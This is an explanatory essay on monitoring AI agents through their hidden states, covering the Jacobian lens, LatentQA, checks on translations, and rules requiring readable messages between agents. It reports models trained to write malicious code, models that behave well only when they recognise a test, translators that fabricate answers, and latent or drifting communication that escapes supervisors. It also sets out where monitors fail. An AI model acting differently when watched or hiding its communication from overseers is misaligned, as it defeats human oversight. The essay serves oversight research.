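If models do less of their reasoning in text, monitors could read their hidden states instead. The simplest such monitor is a classifier, a small program trained to recognise one pattern, such as the states that tend to accompany deception. Goodfire sells a monitoring product based on such classifiers. They take little compute to run, but each one detects only what its developers trained it to recognise.

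Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more general tool, the Jacobian lens, and used it on Anthropic's Claude models. For each hidden state, it lists the words that the state makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. The calculation is:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the hidden state at some layer. J is a table of how much each number in the model's last layer changes, on average, when each number in h changes slightly. W is the model's own table for turning the last layer into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one.

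Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 2 and 1. If a small increase in the first number raises the score for "bug" by three times that increase, and a small increase in the second lowers the score by the size of that increase, the rates for "bug" are 3 and −1. Its score is then 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the rates for "done" are 1 and 2, its score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so "bug" ranks first on the list.

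Gurnee and colleagues average J over a thousand texts and over all later positions in each. In a single sentence, a state might push the model towards "bug" only because of the surrounding words. After averaging, the lens mostly picks out ideas the model could put into words in many situations.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In two models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, the lens showed words that matched the hidden behaviour. A model that tended to write malicious code had "secretly" and "trick" in its internal states.

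The result is still a list of words without grammar. A supervisor who saw "secretly" and "trick" would know to look more closely, but not who is tricking whom, and the same words might appear when an honest model reads a crime novel. The basic lens also misses ideas that take more than one token to name, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Other researchers train a language model to describe hidden states in full sentences. In *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues trained a model to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them. A supervisor could then ask it whether an agent was planning to delete a file. Its answers are much easier to read than a list of words, but the model can also fabricate them much more easily.

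There seem to be no published tests of the Jacobian lens on messages between agents. It should work best when an agent passes its hidden states to an identical copy, since the lens already reads hidden states. A KV cache is harder to read because it holds keys and values that the model computed from the hidden states. An adapter or heavy compression would change the numbers further. For some communication methods, a supervisor might do better to read the sender's hidden states before the sender makes the cache.

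### Checking a translation

A fluent translation of a model's internal states may be wrong, and the supervisor can't compare it with the states themselves. But she can change those states and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the translation were right.

The Jacobian lens gives each word a direction in a model's hidden state. Suppose a model is about to name a country's capital, and its hidden state has a strength of 5 in the direction for "France" and 1 in the direction for "Japan". Researchers can swap the two values and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the model now answers "Tokyo" instead of "Paris", the lens has found something the model was using. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in the hidden state, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

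Researchers can also remove the states that the lens finds. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed all the states that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model had recognised the test. Removing the states behind those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. This result is strong evidence that the words meant roughly what they seemed to mean, and it implies that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on recognising that it is being tested.

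These checks support the words that the lens shows, but they provide much less evidence about what it leaves out. Most of the model's internal activity lies outside the part that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures even that part incompletely. A supervisor who sees "trick" has a reason to investigate, but the word's absence doesn't show that the model is honest.

Translations in full sentences have done worse. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a translating model could do well on the usual tests without seeing the other model's internal states, because it could work out plausible answers from its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in latent communication, where the receiver did just as well after they swapped the caches. A fair test has to use facts that the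 translator could not guess, such as a random code word that only the other model has read.

The same idea would work for messages between agents. Researchers could translate a latent message into English and give only the English to another copy of the receiver. If that copy did the task as well as a copy given the original message, the translation would contain what the receiver needed for the task. The translation could still leave out harmful content unrelated to the task, so researchers would also have to plant such content in messages and check whether the translation included it.

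### Requiring agents to write readable text

A simpler proposal is to forbid latent communication and make agents write to each other in text people can read. This would keep the record that monitors and investigators depend on. In July, neither the investigators nor their AI analysts could have traced the agents' assignments and vetoes if the message board had held only caches.

The rule would slow projects down somewhat, because latent communication was roughly three to eight times as fast as text in the experiments so far. The size of the effect depends on how much of their time agents spend on messages. If they spend a fifth of it, making messages eight times as fast would make the whole project only 1.2 times as fast. If they spend four-fifths, the project would go 3.3 times as fast, and a company that kept to text would be at a serious disadvantage.

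The rule would also be hard to define. Liu's survey of latent communication mentions methods that train a single model to do internally what several agents used to do by debating. Such a model sends no messages, so a ban on unreadable messages would not affect it. Looped models raise the same problem. A useful rule would have to limit how much a system can work out between one piece of readable text and the next, whether within one model or between several.

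No industry standard requires readable communication. OpenAI has come closest to a commitment, because it has a rule against training on the reasoning and calls monitorability a core goal of its research. But it released Astra after finding that monitorability had fallen, and its commitment covers a model's reasoning, not messages that agents may send each other. Korbak and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that companies publish measurements of monitorability, which OpenAI has done, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, asked Pachocki to lead work on a common standard with precise technical specifications.

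In November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become until monitoring reaches "a certain concrete milestone". *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. The choice of milestone matters just as much, because if it were a score on a known set of tests, companies could train their models to do well on those tests without making them easier to monitor in other situations.

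Even a strict rule would not guarantee that people understand the text. Schulz (2025) distinguishes several ways, other than deliberately hiding a message, that written reasoning can become unreadable. The language can drift away from ordinary English, as it did in Emergence World, or the words can be clear while the reasoning is alien. For example, an agent might write in perfect English that a factory should close a valve because of the pattern of last month's deliveries, and be right, even though no engineer can follow its reasons.

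Developers can test for drift by having another model rewrite each message in plain English before the receiver gets it. If the agents do as well as before, the plain version contains what they need, and supervisors can read it instead of the original. If they do worse, the rewriting lost something that the original wording carried. Rewriting doesn't help supervisors understand alien reasoning, because an accurate plain-English version of the message about the valve would be just as hard to follow.
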